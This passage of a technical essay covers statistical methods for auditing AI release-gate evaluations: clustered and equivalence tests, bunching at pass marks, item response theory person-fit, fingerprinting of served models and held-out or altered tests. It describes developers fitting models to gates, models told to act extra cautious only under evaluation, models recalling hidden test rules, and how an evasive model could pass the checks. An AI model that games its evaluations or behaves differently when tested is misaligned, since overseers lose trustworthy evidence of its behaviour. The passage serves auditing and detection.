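A five-point rise in the gate adds one point to the aggregate, or about one standard error. Chance alone would move the aggregate by at least that much nearly a third of the time. A test of the aggregate would therefore have shown no significant change even without the offsetting falls.

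Even if the gate had gone from 364 passes to a perfect 400 and nothing else had changed, the aggregate would have risen by 1.8 points, with a z of about 1.9, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for significance.

Item records help only a little. If 8% of marks changed in every component, as they did in the gate, the aggregate's standard error would fall to 0.63 points, and a one-point rise would give a z of 1.6. An auditor who receives only aggregates therefore has almost no chance of detecting a change confined to one component, even with careful statistics.

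### Related items and repeated runs

All the statistical tests so far assume that each item is separate evidence. Release tests often break this assumption, because writing 80 scenarios and making five variants of each takes less work than writing 400 scenarios. If a model learns to ask before paying an invoice, it may start passing all five versions of the invoice scenario, but those five passes give the auditor only one piece of separate evidence.

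Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for this. Let dᵢ be the change in an item's mark (+1 if newly passed, −1 if newly failed, 0 if unchanged), and let d̄ be the average change. For each group c of related items, add up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ to get a total D_c. The clustered standard error is then

SE = (1/n) √(Σ D_c²).

Items that change together produce large group totals, which increase the standard error. Miller found that on two real tests with related questions, the clustered standard errors of single scores were 1.9 and 3.0 times the simple ones. On a third test, the difference was only 10%.

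If the invented gate has 80 scenarios with five variants each, and changes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.73, and the paired z falls from 3.54 to 2.04. The p-value becomes 0.04, which is significant if the gate was named in advance, but correcting for five components raises it to 0.2. An auditor should therefore ask how the items were written before running the test.

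Models can give different answers when asked the same question again. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements paired and clustered tests for evaluation results, notes that one model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking every question several times reduces this noise, but ten answers to each of 400 questions are not 4,000 independent results. The auditor should therefore average the answers to each question and compare the 400 averages.

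In Miller's example of a 198-question test, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats help less and less because they can't remove the chance variation in which questions the test contains. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make scores steadier. A different temperature can change the model's behaviour, and the test would then measure a different configuration from the one planned for release.

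Auditors can check the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice. On the questions about seeking resources or power, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. He also found that the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. If an auditor's method finds significant changes in an unchanged model much more than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the method or the test setup.

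### How small a change the tests can find

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. A common target is 80% power with a 5% limit for false alarms, and the smallest change that meets this target is about 2.8 standard errors. For paired results on independent items, where a fraction f of the marks change, the smallest detectable change is

δ = 2.8 × √(f/n).

With 400 items and 8% of marks changing, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 4.0 points. The invented rise of five points was large enough to find, but a smaller one could have decided the release, because the new model cleared the gate by only four items, or one point. The test would detect a real one-point change only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 6,300 items.

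Detection is also hardest when the old model was already close to passing. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, a rise from 91% to the minimum of 95% has a p-value of 0.03, or 0.13 after correction for five components. A rise from 93% to 95% has an uncorrected p-value of 0.23. A significance test is therefore unlikely to detect a selective change when the developer needs only a small increase to pass.

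Real safety tests can be less sensitive than the invented one. Where Kaplan reports the smallest detectable change, it ranges from about 3 points on his most precise set of questions to 23 points on a set of 35 harmful requests. Adding questions would have helped more than improving the grader, because most of the noise came from the models' own variability.

An auditor who suspects the grader has changed can score the saved answers with both the old and new graders. If the new grader turned six failures into passes, that count is exact for those answers, so no significance test is needed. Statistical power matters when the model may have changed, because the auditor then wants to know how the model would do on items outside the test.

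### Showing that a score stayed the same

Finding "no significant change" in four of the five components doesn't show that the model is otherwise unchanged, because a small enough test is likely to miss even a large change. To support a claim of stability, the developer has to show that any real change is smaller than some stated amount.

The standard equivalence test is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. The auditor chooses a margin m, the largest change that would not matter, before seeing the results. One test checks whether the data rule out a fall of m or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise of m or more. The score counts as equivalent only if the data rule out both. In practice, the auditor checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m.

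For truthfulness in the invented suite, the change was −1 point with a standard error of 2.62, so the 90% interval runs from −5.3 to +3.3. This is consistent with no change, but also with a fall as large as the gate's rise. None of the four other components can be shown to be stable within three points, and only two (refusing harmful requests and resisting injected instructions) can be shown to be stable within five. The aggregate's interval is narrower, from −1.6 to +1.6, so a developer could correctly certify that the overall score was stable within two points even though the gate had moved by five.

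*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined public results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17% of items went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. For most of the 1,707 comparisons, the data could show neither a difference nor equivalence within two points. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality practically unchanged, and none had stated a margin in advance.

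The number of items needed to show equivalence grows with the share of marks that change and with the inverse square of the margin. Singh's formula for paired results is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / m²,

which gives 1,855 items for a two-point margin when 12% of marks change, the typical rate in the public results. Singh describes this as 80% power when the models are truly equal. But an estimate can then miss on either side of zero, so the formula as written gives only 60%. For 80% power the second number has to be 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 2,570 items. With the 8% of changed marks in the invented gate, a component would need about 1,700 items, more than four times what it has.

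The choice of margin can decide the result. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a ten-point margin to compare scores in the two languages. For four models, McNemar's test found a significant difference of at most 4.8 points, so their scores were both significantly different and equivalent within the margin. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but in the invented gate it would make 91% and 96% equivalent, although one score blocks the release and the other permits it.

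*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale and gives reasons for it. One is that three points is small compared with the spread of the scores. The paper also reports results for margins of five and seven. Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own computation, and let readers decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. For truthfulness in the invented suite, that margin would be 5.3 points.

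Equivalence also holds only for the settings tested. One of Kaplan's models, trained on data that was three-quarters harmful, differed from a model trained on good advice by 1.2 points on questions about seeking resources or power. The 95% interval, −3.2 to +1.4, would satisfy a five-point margin. When he switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the difference grew to 30 points.

### Scores that bunch just past a pass mark

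If people push failing results over a pass mark, a large set of results should contain too few scores just below the mark and too many at or just above it. The best-known example comes from the Regents examinations, which New York high-school students take to graduate. Teachers at the student's own school used to grade them, and the main pass mark was 65 out of 100. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) analysed about 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010 in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*.

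They estimated what the distribution of scores would have looked like without manipulation. To do this they counted the exams at each score, left out the scores around the pass marks, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. If F(s) is the actual share of exams with score s and F̂(s) is the share on the curve, the estimated share of inflated exams is

B = ½ [ Σ_below (F̂(s) − F(s)) + Σ_above (F(s) − F̂(s)) ].

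The first sum is the shortage of exams just below the mark, and the second is the surplus at or just above it. Every inflated exam should appear in both, so they averaged the two. They chose which scores to leave out based on the grading rules rather than the shape of the data. For example, schools had to regrade maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, which gave teachers an obvious opportunity to inflate those scores.

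Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated about 6% of all the exams and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just below a pass mark. Tests for younger pupils in the same city, which the state graded centrally, had no jump in the number of scores at the pass mark. In 2011 the state banned regrading of near misses, and the inflated share of near misses at the 65 mark dropped from over 60% to between 13% and 17%. It fell to almost zero at schools that joined a trial of central grading in 2012 but stayed at about 12% at the others. The changes after these reforms make the evidence that teachers inflated scores much stronger than the bunching of scores at the pass marks would alone.

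Dee and colleagues argue that even if teachers were correcting grading mistakes, this would still be manipulation, because they would have been correcting only the mistakes that hurt students, and only until the student passed. The same argument applies to a developer that repairs faults in a release test until its model passes.

The method is weak for model releases because there are so few. Suppose an auditor finds ten gate scores very close to a pass mark, and half would fall on each side without manipulation. If developers pushed 44% of the near misses over the mark, about seven of the ten would pass. A simple test needs at least nine passes for significance at the 5% level, so it would detect the manipulation less than one time in five. An 80% chance of detection would require about 30 such scores, all from gates with clear and comparable pass marks.

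Bunching among released models can also have an innocent cause, since developers are supposed to fix a failing model and test it again. Dee and colleagues avoided this problem by using each student's first attempt at an exam. The equivalent for models would be the first gate score of every candidate, including abandoned ones, but developers rarely publish these scores.

An auditor with access to internal records has more data to test, because a developer may have hundreds of scores from saved copies of a model. Some graders also rate each answer on a scale and then apply a cut-off, so a single gate can produce 400 ratings, which the auditor can check for a surplus just past the cut-off. Whole-number scales and a grader's tendency to give certain scores also produce spikes, so the auditor should compare the ratings with those for a component that doesn't affect the release.

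### Causes and motives

A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a better model, a corrected grader, an easier test or training on lookalike scenarios could each produce 26 new passes and 6 new failures. In a small experiment, Singh changed only the rule that extracts a model's final answer, and the score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% although the model's output was the same. A significance test would have found very strong evidence of a difference, but anyone who took it for a difference between models would have been wrong. To find the cause, an auditor needs other evidence, such as cross-scoring, new test items or the pattern of answers to individual items.

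Statistics are even less help in establishing why someone changed the scores. Dee and colleagues could show that teachers had inflated scores deliberately, because the surplus sat so precisely at the pass marks, but they could not identify the individual exams or the teachers' motives. A desire to make schools look good or to earn bonuses does not seem to explain the inflation. Teachers had inflated 60% of near misses before the introduction of accountability rules that rewarded better results, compared with 42% afterwards. In a randomised trial that tied staff pay partly to the exams, the rate was 41% at schools with the bonus and 44% at those without it. Dee and colleagues suggest that sparing students who had barely failed had become a "cultural norm".

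## Patterns in the answers to individual items

Two models can pass the same number of items but differ greatly in which ones they pass. One may pass the items that nearly every model passes and fail the hard ones, while the other does the reverse. A test on component totals cannot distinguish them, but the second pattern is strange enough to investigate.

Auditors can use item response theory to measure how unusual a pattern of answers is. Test designers use it for human exams such as the GRE, an American admission test. Researchers apply it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker.

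### How the theory predicts an answer

The theory gives each test-taker an ability and places each item's difficulty on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, an item also has a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The chance that model m passes item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))),

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The scale's unit is the logit. On an item with a discrimination of 1, one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

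"Ability" here means only the tendency to give the answers a test rewards. On a test of harmful requests, the most "able" model is the one that refuses most reliably.

Researchers estimate all these numbers together from a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each item. They choose the values that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes four items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, each with a discrimination of 1. Its chances of passing them are 88%, 73%, 27% and 12%. Item response theory assumes that answers are independent once ability is fixed, so the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. The probability of passing the two easy items and failing the two hard ones is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.41.

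| Difficulties of the items passed | Score | Probability of the pattern | Person-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| −2 and 1 | 50% | 0.056 | −0.89 |
| −1 and 2 | 50% | 0.008 | −2.69 |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 0.001 | −4.49 |

The first pattern is about 400 times as likely as the last. Every row has the same score and the same estimated ability, because when all items have equal discrimination, the estimate depends only on the number of passes.

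### Measuring how improbable a pattern is

The last column of the table is a person-fit statistic called l_z. If xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

l_z = Σ (xⱼ − Pⱼ)wⱼ / √(Σ wⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)), where wⱼ = log(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)).

The weight wⱼ is positive for items the model will probably pass and negative for items it will probably fail. Unexpected failures and unexpected passes therefore both lower the total. The denominator is the total's standard deviation, so ordinary patterns score around 0 and strange ones well below 0.

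If the auditor knew the model's true ability, l_z on a long test would follow the standard normal curve. In practice, the auditor estimates ability from the same answers, which narrows the spread of l_z. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) derives a correction and explains why using the normal curve without it flags too few test-takers. An auditor can also avoid the problem by setting the cutoff from the l_z scores of real models.

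### An audit of models told to be cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took this second approach in an August 2026 study that combined eight public safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They dropped items on which all the models had the same result, leaving 5,067, and fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately.

The analysis used three factors because one ability could not describe the whole suite. Strictness in refusing was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with the handling of harm that depends on context (0.65). The analysis gives strong support for at least two factors, but the third is less certain. It rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are also the only two that grade by searching for set strings of text, so it may partly reflect the grading method. An auditor of a mixed suite should therefore calculate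 person-fit within each component.

The audit used 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Models were told in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied to every item. In others, it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Each instruction came in three versions, one plain, one that gave the model a persona, and one that offered an incentive.

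The test flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, which gave a false-positive rate of 10% among the 171 unaltered models. A normal distribution would have put the cutoff for that rate at −1.28. The auditor did not know which runs were altered and had no earlier results from the suspect model.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest harm category | 28 of 31 | 90% |
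| Only on a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Everywhere | 11 of 31 | 35% |

The category-targeted runs most resemble a retuned gate because the model improves where it was weakest. It then passes items that are hard for a model of its overall ability but still fails easier ones elsewhere. With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 97%. A shorter test may also work, because with 100 items, person-fit flagged all 11 of the category-targeted runs that used the plain instruction.

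A false-positive rate of 10% is high for a check that could delay a release. An auditor who ran the check separately on five components of an honest model would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results were independent. A flag is therefore a reason to read the answers and ask for records.

Person-fit missed most of the uniform runs because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. Person-fit could miss the change in the invented gate on unauthorised actions for the same reason. If the new model's 16 remaining failures are all on scenarios that most models find hard, its pattern of answers is normal, even if the developer trained it on the whole component.

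### Comparing a model with its own past

To catch uniform changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. They flagged a run if the two estimates differed by more than the smallest gap that 40 items can reliably detect. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the two selective kinds.

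This ability-shift test caught 84% of the uniform runs. Combined with person-fit, it caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind. Person-fit alone flags 10% of honest models, and the combination flags a model if either test does, so the combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%.

The comparison needs a trustworthy earlier result from the same model. A new model is supposed to differ from its predecessor, so a large shift between the two could be the improvement the developer claims. The test is more useful for comparing a model's results before release with its results in ordinary use.

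Such comparisons can use few items. An item is most informative when the model has about a 50% chance of passing it, so a program can choose each new item based on the model's answers so far. On three of the benchmarks, ten items chosen this way estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. An auditor could repeat a test that short on every saved copy of a model, though a fixed short test would be easier to train on if it leaked.

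All the altered models in the study were prompted, not trained, to behave differently under test, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that trained models may be harder to catch. They also did not test a model trained to evade these checks. Such a model could look normal by failing a plausible number of hard items and passing nearly all the easy ones. The detection rates therefore apply to crude, selective changes.

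### Checking that the released model is the one tested

A valid gate result is of little use if the developer tests one model and serves another. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that providers may quietly serve a compressed or retrained version to save money or change the model's behaviour. Outsiders usually see only the model's answers.

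A response fingerprint is a saved set of a model's answers to chosen items. The auditor later gives the public service the same items, counts the disagreements and checks which known model the new answers match best. This can distinguish models with the same ability. Among 134 models, a 40-item ability test could not distinguish 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs. Those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, and every pair among the 134 models disagreed on at least 284.

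Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this method on 16 services with 500 items each and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It could not distinguish two catalogue entries, which appeared to be the same model under different names.

The number of disagreements that should cause concern depends on the grader, because a model's answers vary between runs and graders differ in how often that variation changes the result. With one grader, services' results typically differed from their own earlier results on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can move an answer across the grader's pass mark, the figure was 25%. One service's TruthfulQA answers disagreed with those from two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Resampling predicted only 2.0%, so the study concludes that the service's behaviour had changed. The gap from the typical 25% is much smaller, so an auditor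 should establish a baseline for each service by repeating the test several times at the start.

Other methods compare the service with a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that raised no excessive false alarms on 26 honest services and detected a 10% rate of substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents in fees. A fingerprint needs only saved answers, but these methods need a genuine copy, which an outside auditor of a closed model lacks unless the developer provides access.

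A matching fingerprint shows that the service still behaves like the tested model on those items, but it does not prove that the weights are identical. A developer who knew the items could train a different model to reproduce the answers.

### Finding the items that became easier

Person-fit analysis produces one result for a model's whole set of answers. Differential item functioning analysis tests whether particular items are easier or harder for some test-takers than for others of the same ability. In human exams, analysts often use the Mantel-Haenszel procedure for this. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* explains that the procedure sorts people into bands by total score, then compares how often two groups in each band pass the item.

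An auditor with one suspect model has no group to put in those bands, but can pool similar items and add a term to the formula:

log(P / (1 − P)) = aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ) + δgⱼ.

Here gⱼ is 1 for the suspect items and 0 for the rest, and δ measures how much easier the suspect items are for this model than its ability predicts. *CurveShift* (2026) uses a term like this to test whether newer models improved more on hard items than on others. It first estimates ability from the easy and medium items alone, then holds that estimate fixed while measuring δ.

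The order matters because higher scores on the suspect items would otherwise raise the ability estimate and hide part of the effect. For a rough calculation, suppose that all items within a component of the invented suite are equally hard and have a discrimination of 1. The gate rose by 0.86 logits while the other four components fell by an average of 0.12, so the gate rose 0.99 logits relative to them. If the auditor includes the gate in the average, the difference shrinks to 0.79.

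The items that set the ability estimate are called anchors. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that results can mislead if the anchors function differently between the groups being compared. One remedy, purification, drops flagged items from the anchor set and repeats the estimate, but it works only if most items are sound. If someone retuned several components at once, the auditor would need anchors from outside the suite.

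For whole components, this mostly repeats the comparison of totals. Item records are more useful within the release gate. Suppose half of the 400 scenarios were in a file the developer had shared with its training team.

| Gate scenarios (invented figures) | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 in the shared file | 182 (91%) | 198 (99%) |
| 200 others | 182 (91%) | 186 (93%) |
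| **All 400** | **364 (91%)** | **384 (96%)** |

If the two halves are equally hard for other models, δ is log(0.99/0.01) − log(0.93/0.07), or about 2.0 logits. The new model failed two scenarios in the file and 14 outside it, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about four times in a thousand. The model scores 93% on the scenarios outside the file and would fail the gate on those alone.

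The auditor has to choose how to group the items before looking at the answers, as with the choice of which component to test. Useful groupings include those by author, template, date of last edit and whether the training team had access.

Running other models on the same items helps to show whether a new model scored higher because the test became easier or because someone fitted the model to the test. If every model does better on an edited scenario than on the original, the edit probably explains the gain. If only the new model does better, the cause is more likely to be in its training.

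### Innocent and suspicious differences

Many items function differently for ordinary reasons. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), an average of 48% of the items in a maths benchmark had a significantly different difficulty than in English, across ten languages. An auditor who treated every such difference as evidence of tampering would wrongly flag about half the items. Two models with similar overall performance can also have real strengths on different groups of questions, which *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) represents by placing models and items on a shared map.

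Comparing two wordings of the same item rules out some of these innocent causes. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) treats contamination as a kind of differential item functioning. A model that memorised the published wording should do better on it than on a paraphrase, while a model that has the skill being tested should do equally well on both.

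The first attempt was to group models by whether the benchmark came out before the model did. This failed because newer models are both more exposed to the benchmark and more capable. On one maths benchmark, two reasonable ways of averaging the effect gave results with opposite signs.

The paraphrase comparison worked better on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test items raised scores on the original wording by 18.7 percentage points relative to the paraphrases, after adjustment for their difficulty. The method flagged 62% to 86% of the contaminated models, depending on how they had been contaminated. It did not flag any model trained only on legitimate material, but there were just two.

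The adjustment is essential because paraphrasing can make items harder. On one benchmark, the harder wording lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points. The method missed every model trained on the paraphrases, and Xiao and Cheng could detect those models only by adding newly written items.

The main finding, that contamination rarely changes the ranking of public models, offers little reassurance for a release gate with a fixed pass mark. The comparison also cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally.

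A model's agreement with wrong answer keys is another clue. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the official answer. An AI judge agreed that the key was wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. On preference tests, one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the flagged official answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models.

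A model's agreement with mistakes that better models reject has few legitimate explanations, so the result suggests that the model had learned the answer key or that its developer had tuned it to the benchmark. Land and Bikel cannot tell which, and they add that a model's answers may match the benchmark's labelling patterns for other reasons. An auditor could apply the same check to a release test by keeping a list of items that the grader is known to mark wrongly and seeing whether a new model scores unusually well on them.

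### How many other models the method needs

Person-fit, the ability-shift test and the formula for differential item functioning all need reliable item difficulties, and estimating these requires answers from many models. Even with well over a hundred models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had trouble estimating discrimination. When they split the models in half, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions for *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can be unreliable when the set of models is small or unusually distributed.

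The number of models can also overstate the evidence, since models from one family tend to make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel excluded near-duplicates and still warn that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent models. A developer that calibrates its gate on 30 saved copies of its own model has much less information than 30 independent models would provide.

Calibrations also become outdated, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need new ones. An auditor should keep the old ones too. In a test reported in *DualEval* (2026), researchers secretly changed weak models' failures on hard items to passes, then found the altered entries by comparing each result with its predicted value. The paper recommends preserving clean copies of the results and earlier calibrations for this purpose.

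If a release test is private, someone has to run all 400 scenarios on dozens of outside models. Sending the scenarios to other companies' services would expose the test, so the safest choice is to run open-weight models on the auditor's own machines. Those models may be much weaker than the one under review. If so, the difficulty estimates will be least certain for the hardest scenarios, which are most likely to decide whether a strong model passes.

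## Held-out and altered tests

If someone fitted the new model to the gate's 400 scenarios, or to others like them, much of its gain over the old model should disappear on scenarios from elsewhere. An auditor can therefore test both models on a second set of scenarios that nobody could have used for training or selection, and compare the gain on that set with the gain on the gate. This can work even if the developer trained the model on the whole component, which a person-fit test may miss because the pattern of answers can look normal.

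### Where the comparison items come from

The comparison set that takes the least work is a sealed one, which the test's authors write at the same time as the gate and then lock away. If they write 800 scenarios and randomly assign half to each set, the halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so nobody has to estimate difficulty from other models' answers. All variants of a scenario have to go into the same half, or the sealed half will contain near-copies of items the developer has seen. Some test authors seal everything. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), which presents a set of tasks from banking, consulting, law and medicine, keeps the whole first version closed.

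A sealed test set can reveal that a model memorised the gate's items or passed by luck. It is much worse at revealing that someone fitted the model to the style of those items, because the two sets share authors and templates. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) give an example in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, using a public set of 1,220 steps taken by AI agents, each labelled safe or unsafe. They built a lookup table that records only whether most calls to a given tool were unsafe. They measured its F1, which combines the share of unsafe steps it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The table scored 0.901 on new interactions from familiar domains, but 0.495 on a domain not used to build it.

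An independent author who has not seen the gate's templates can write a set that catches this kind of fitting. The difficulty of the new items is then unknown, and matching it takes some work:

1. For each gate scenario, someone who has seen the gate writes a brief that gives the number of steps, the kind of tool and the kind of temptation, but not the setting or wording. The independent author works from the brief.
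2. The auditor runs both sets on several models that the developer had no hand in.
3. The author revises the new items until those models score about the same on both sets.
4. The auditor freezes the new set before running the old and new models on it.

Matching held-out items to the gate's items in difficulty matters because the same improvement produces different gains on easy and hard items. If an improvement multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on both sets and raises the gate score from 91% to 96%, it would raise a score of 60% on a harder set to about 78%. An auditor who compared the gains of 5 and 18 points would wrongly conclude that the model had improved less on the gate.

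Auditors can also alter familiar items so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, in one gate scenario the model finds an unpaid invoice and should ask before paying it. In the altered version, the user has already authorised payments of that size, so the model should pay. A model that has learned to ask whenever it sees an invoice will ask here too. Altering items takes less work than writing new scenarios, and it shows which part of the situation the model responds to.

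A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still score well on all of these sets, because even a new scenario may look like a test.

### Calculating the excess gain

In a second version of the invented case, the grader is unchanged and an independent author has written 400 fresh scenarios.

| Invented scores | Gate | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 91 | 90 |
| New model | 96 | 91 |
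| **Gain** | **+5** | **+1** |

The excess gain is the gain on the gate minus the gain on the fresh items:

G = (96 − 91) − (91 − 90) = 4 points.

If the model had simply improved, it should have gained about as much on both sets. Here it gained five points on one set but only one on the fresh items.

Four scores contribute chance error to G. If each comes from an independent sample of n items, the standard error is

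SE = √([0.91 × 0.09 + 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.09] / n) = √(0.2922/n).

With 400 items per set this is 2.7 points, so z is about 1.5 and the p-value about 0.14. An excess gain that accounts for most of the improvement is therefore compatible with luck. For an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of four points, each set would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2922 / 0.04² ≈ 1,430 items.

Few developers will write 1,430 fresh scenarios for one gate. Matching the two models' answers item by item roughly halves the number needed. On the gate, the new model passed 26 items that the old model had failed, and failed six that the old model had passed. Suppose the corresponding counts on the fresh set were 18 and 14. The standard error of G then falls to 2.0 points and z rises to 2.0, which is just significant. About 770 items per set would give 80% power.

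The fresh score alone may also be a better basis for the release decision than the excess gain. If the new model's true pass rate on the fresh items were 95%, it would score 91% or lower less than once in a thousand tries. But this matters only if the fresh items are as easy as the gate items. The old model scored one point lower on the fresh items, and with samples of this size, the true difference in difficulty could be anywhere from about −3 to +5 points. If the fresh items were 5 points harder, a score of 91% on them would be equivalent to a pass on the gate. An auditor can narrow this range cheaply by running more outside models on both sets.

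The old model also has to be a fair baseline. If its developer had already fitted it to the release evaluation, its score of 91 is inflated and the excess gain understates the problem.

A score that falls on a capability gate's own test but not on fresh items is suspicious. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. That is a sensible precaution for a model anyone can download. Fresh cyberattack tasks would help show whether the model has lost the skill or only scores lower on familiar tests.

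### Scores on altered tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published on 20 October 2026, alters programming tasks that AI agents may already know. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by allowing only lowercase filenames, and updates the solutions and tests to match. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) had presented the original 113 tasks as resistant to contamination because they were newly written and had no published solutions.

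Lo and Lo found that small changes to the tasks sharply reduced many agents' scores. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ("benchleaking" is their word for contamination), repeated the comparison on their own machines with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

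With 89 tasks, the standard error of each drop would be six to seven points if each task counted as one independent trial. The real error is probably smaller, because both versions use the same tasks and each model tried every task more than once. The drops are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the 2.5-point difference between the two models is too small to show a real difference between them.

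Qin and colleagues suggest that the scores may have dropped because models overfit to specific benchmarks. The altered tasks may also be harder in general, because they depart from common practice or because the edits made the instructions less clear. Separating these explanations requires testing a model that cannot have been fitted to DeepSWE, such as one whose training ended before the tasks came out. If that model also dropped 14 points, the alterations would explain the whole drop.

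For a release gate, the old model can serve as this control. The auditor runs both models on the original and altered scenarios, then calculates the excess gain as before, using the altered scenarios in place of the fresh ones. This cancels out any drop that both models share.

### Rules that the model was never given

A model sometimes gives more direct evidence of contamination by stating part of the test that it should not know. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks through a computer's command line, and hidden tests check the results. In a report of 3 November 2026 that has not been peer-reviewed, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research found that Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes presented rules from the hidden tests as instructions it had received. It did this in 23.3% of attempts, while the earlier Kimi K3 never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1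 Pro still applied the original rule.

Qin and colleagues reran the first part on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a version with repaired tasks and recalibrated limits on time and computing power. An automatic judge checked for hidden rules that appeared neither in the task nor in anything the model had read while working. It found them in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. With this method, hidden rules appeared in 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

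The difference between 9 and 1 is unlikely to be chance. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.02 or lower, however the tasks overlap. The rerun therefore supports the claim that K3.1 Pro does this much more than K3, but not the claim that K3 never does it.

In one example, a task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This is less convincing than it looks because choral voices have conventional ranges, which a model might supply from general musical knowledge. Another example is more convincing. While correcting a measurement of radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra step in the calculation and had a physical reason to take it. It declined, citing a ban in its instructions, but the task contained no such ban. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

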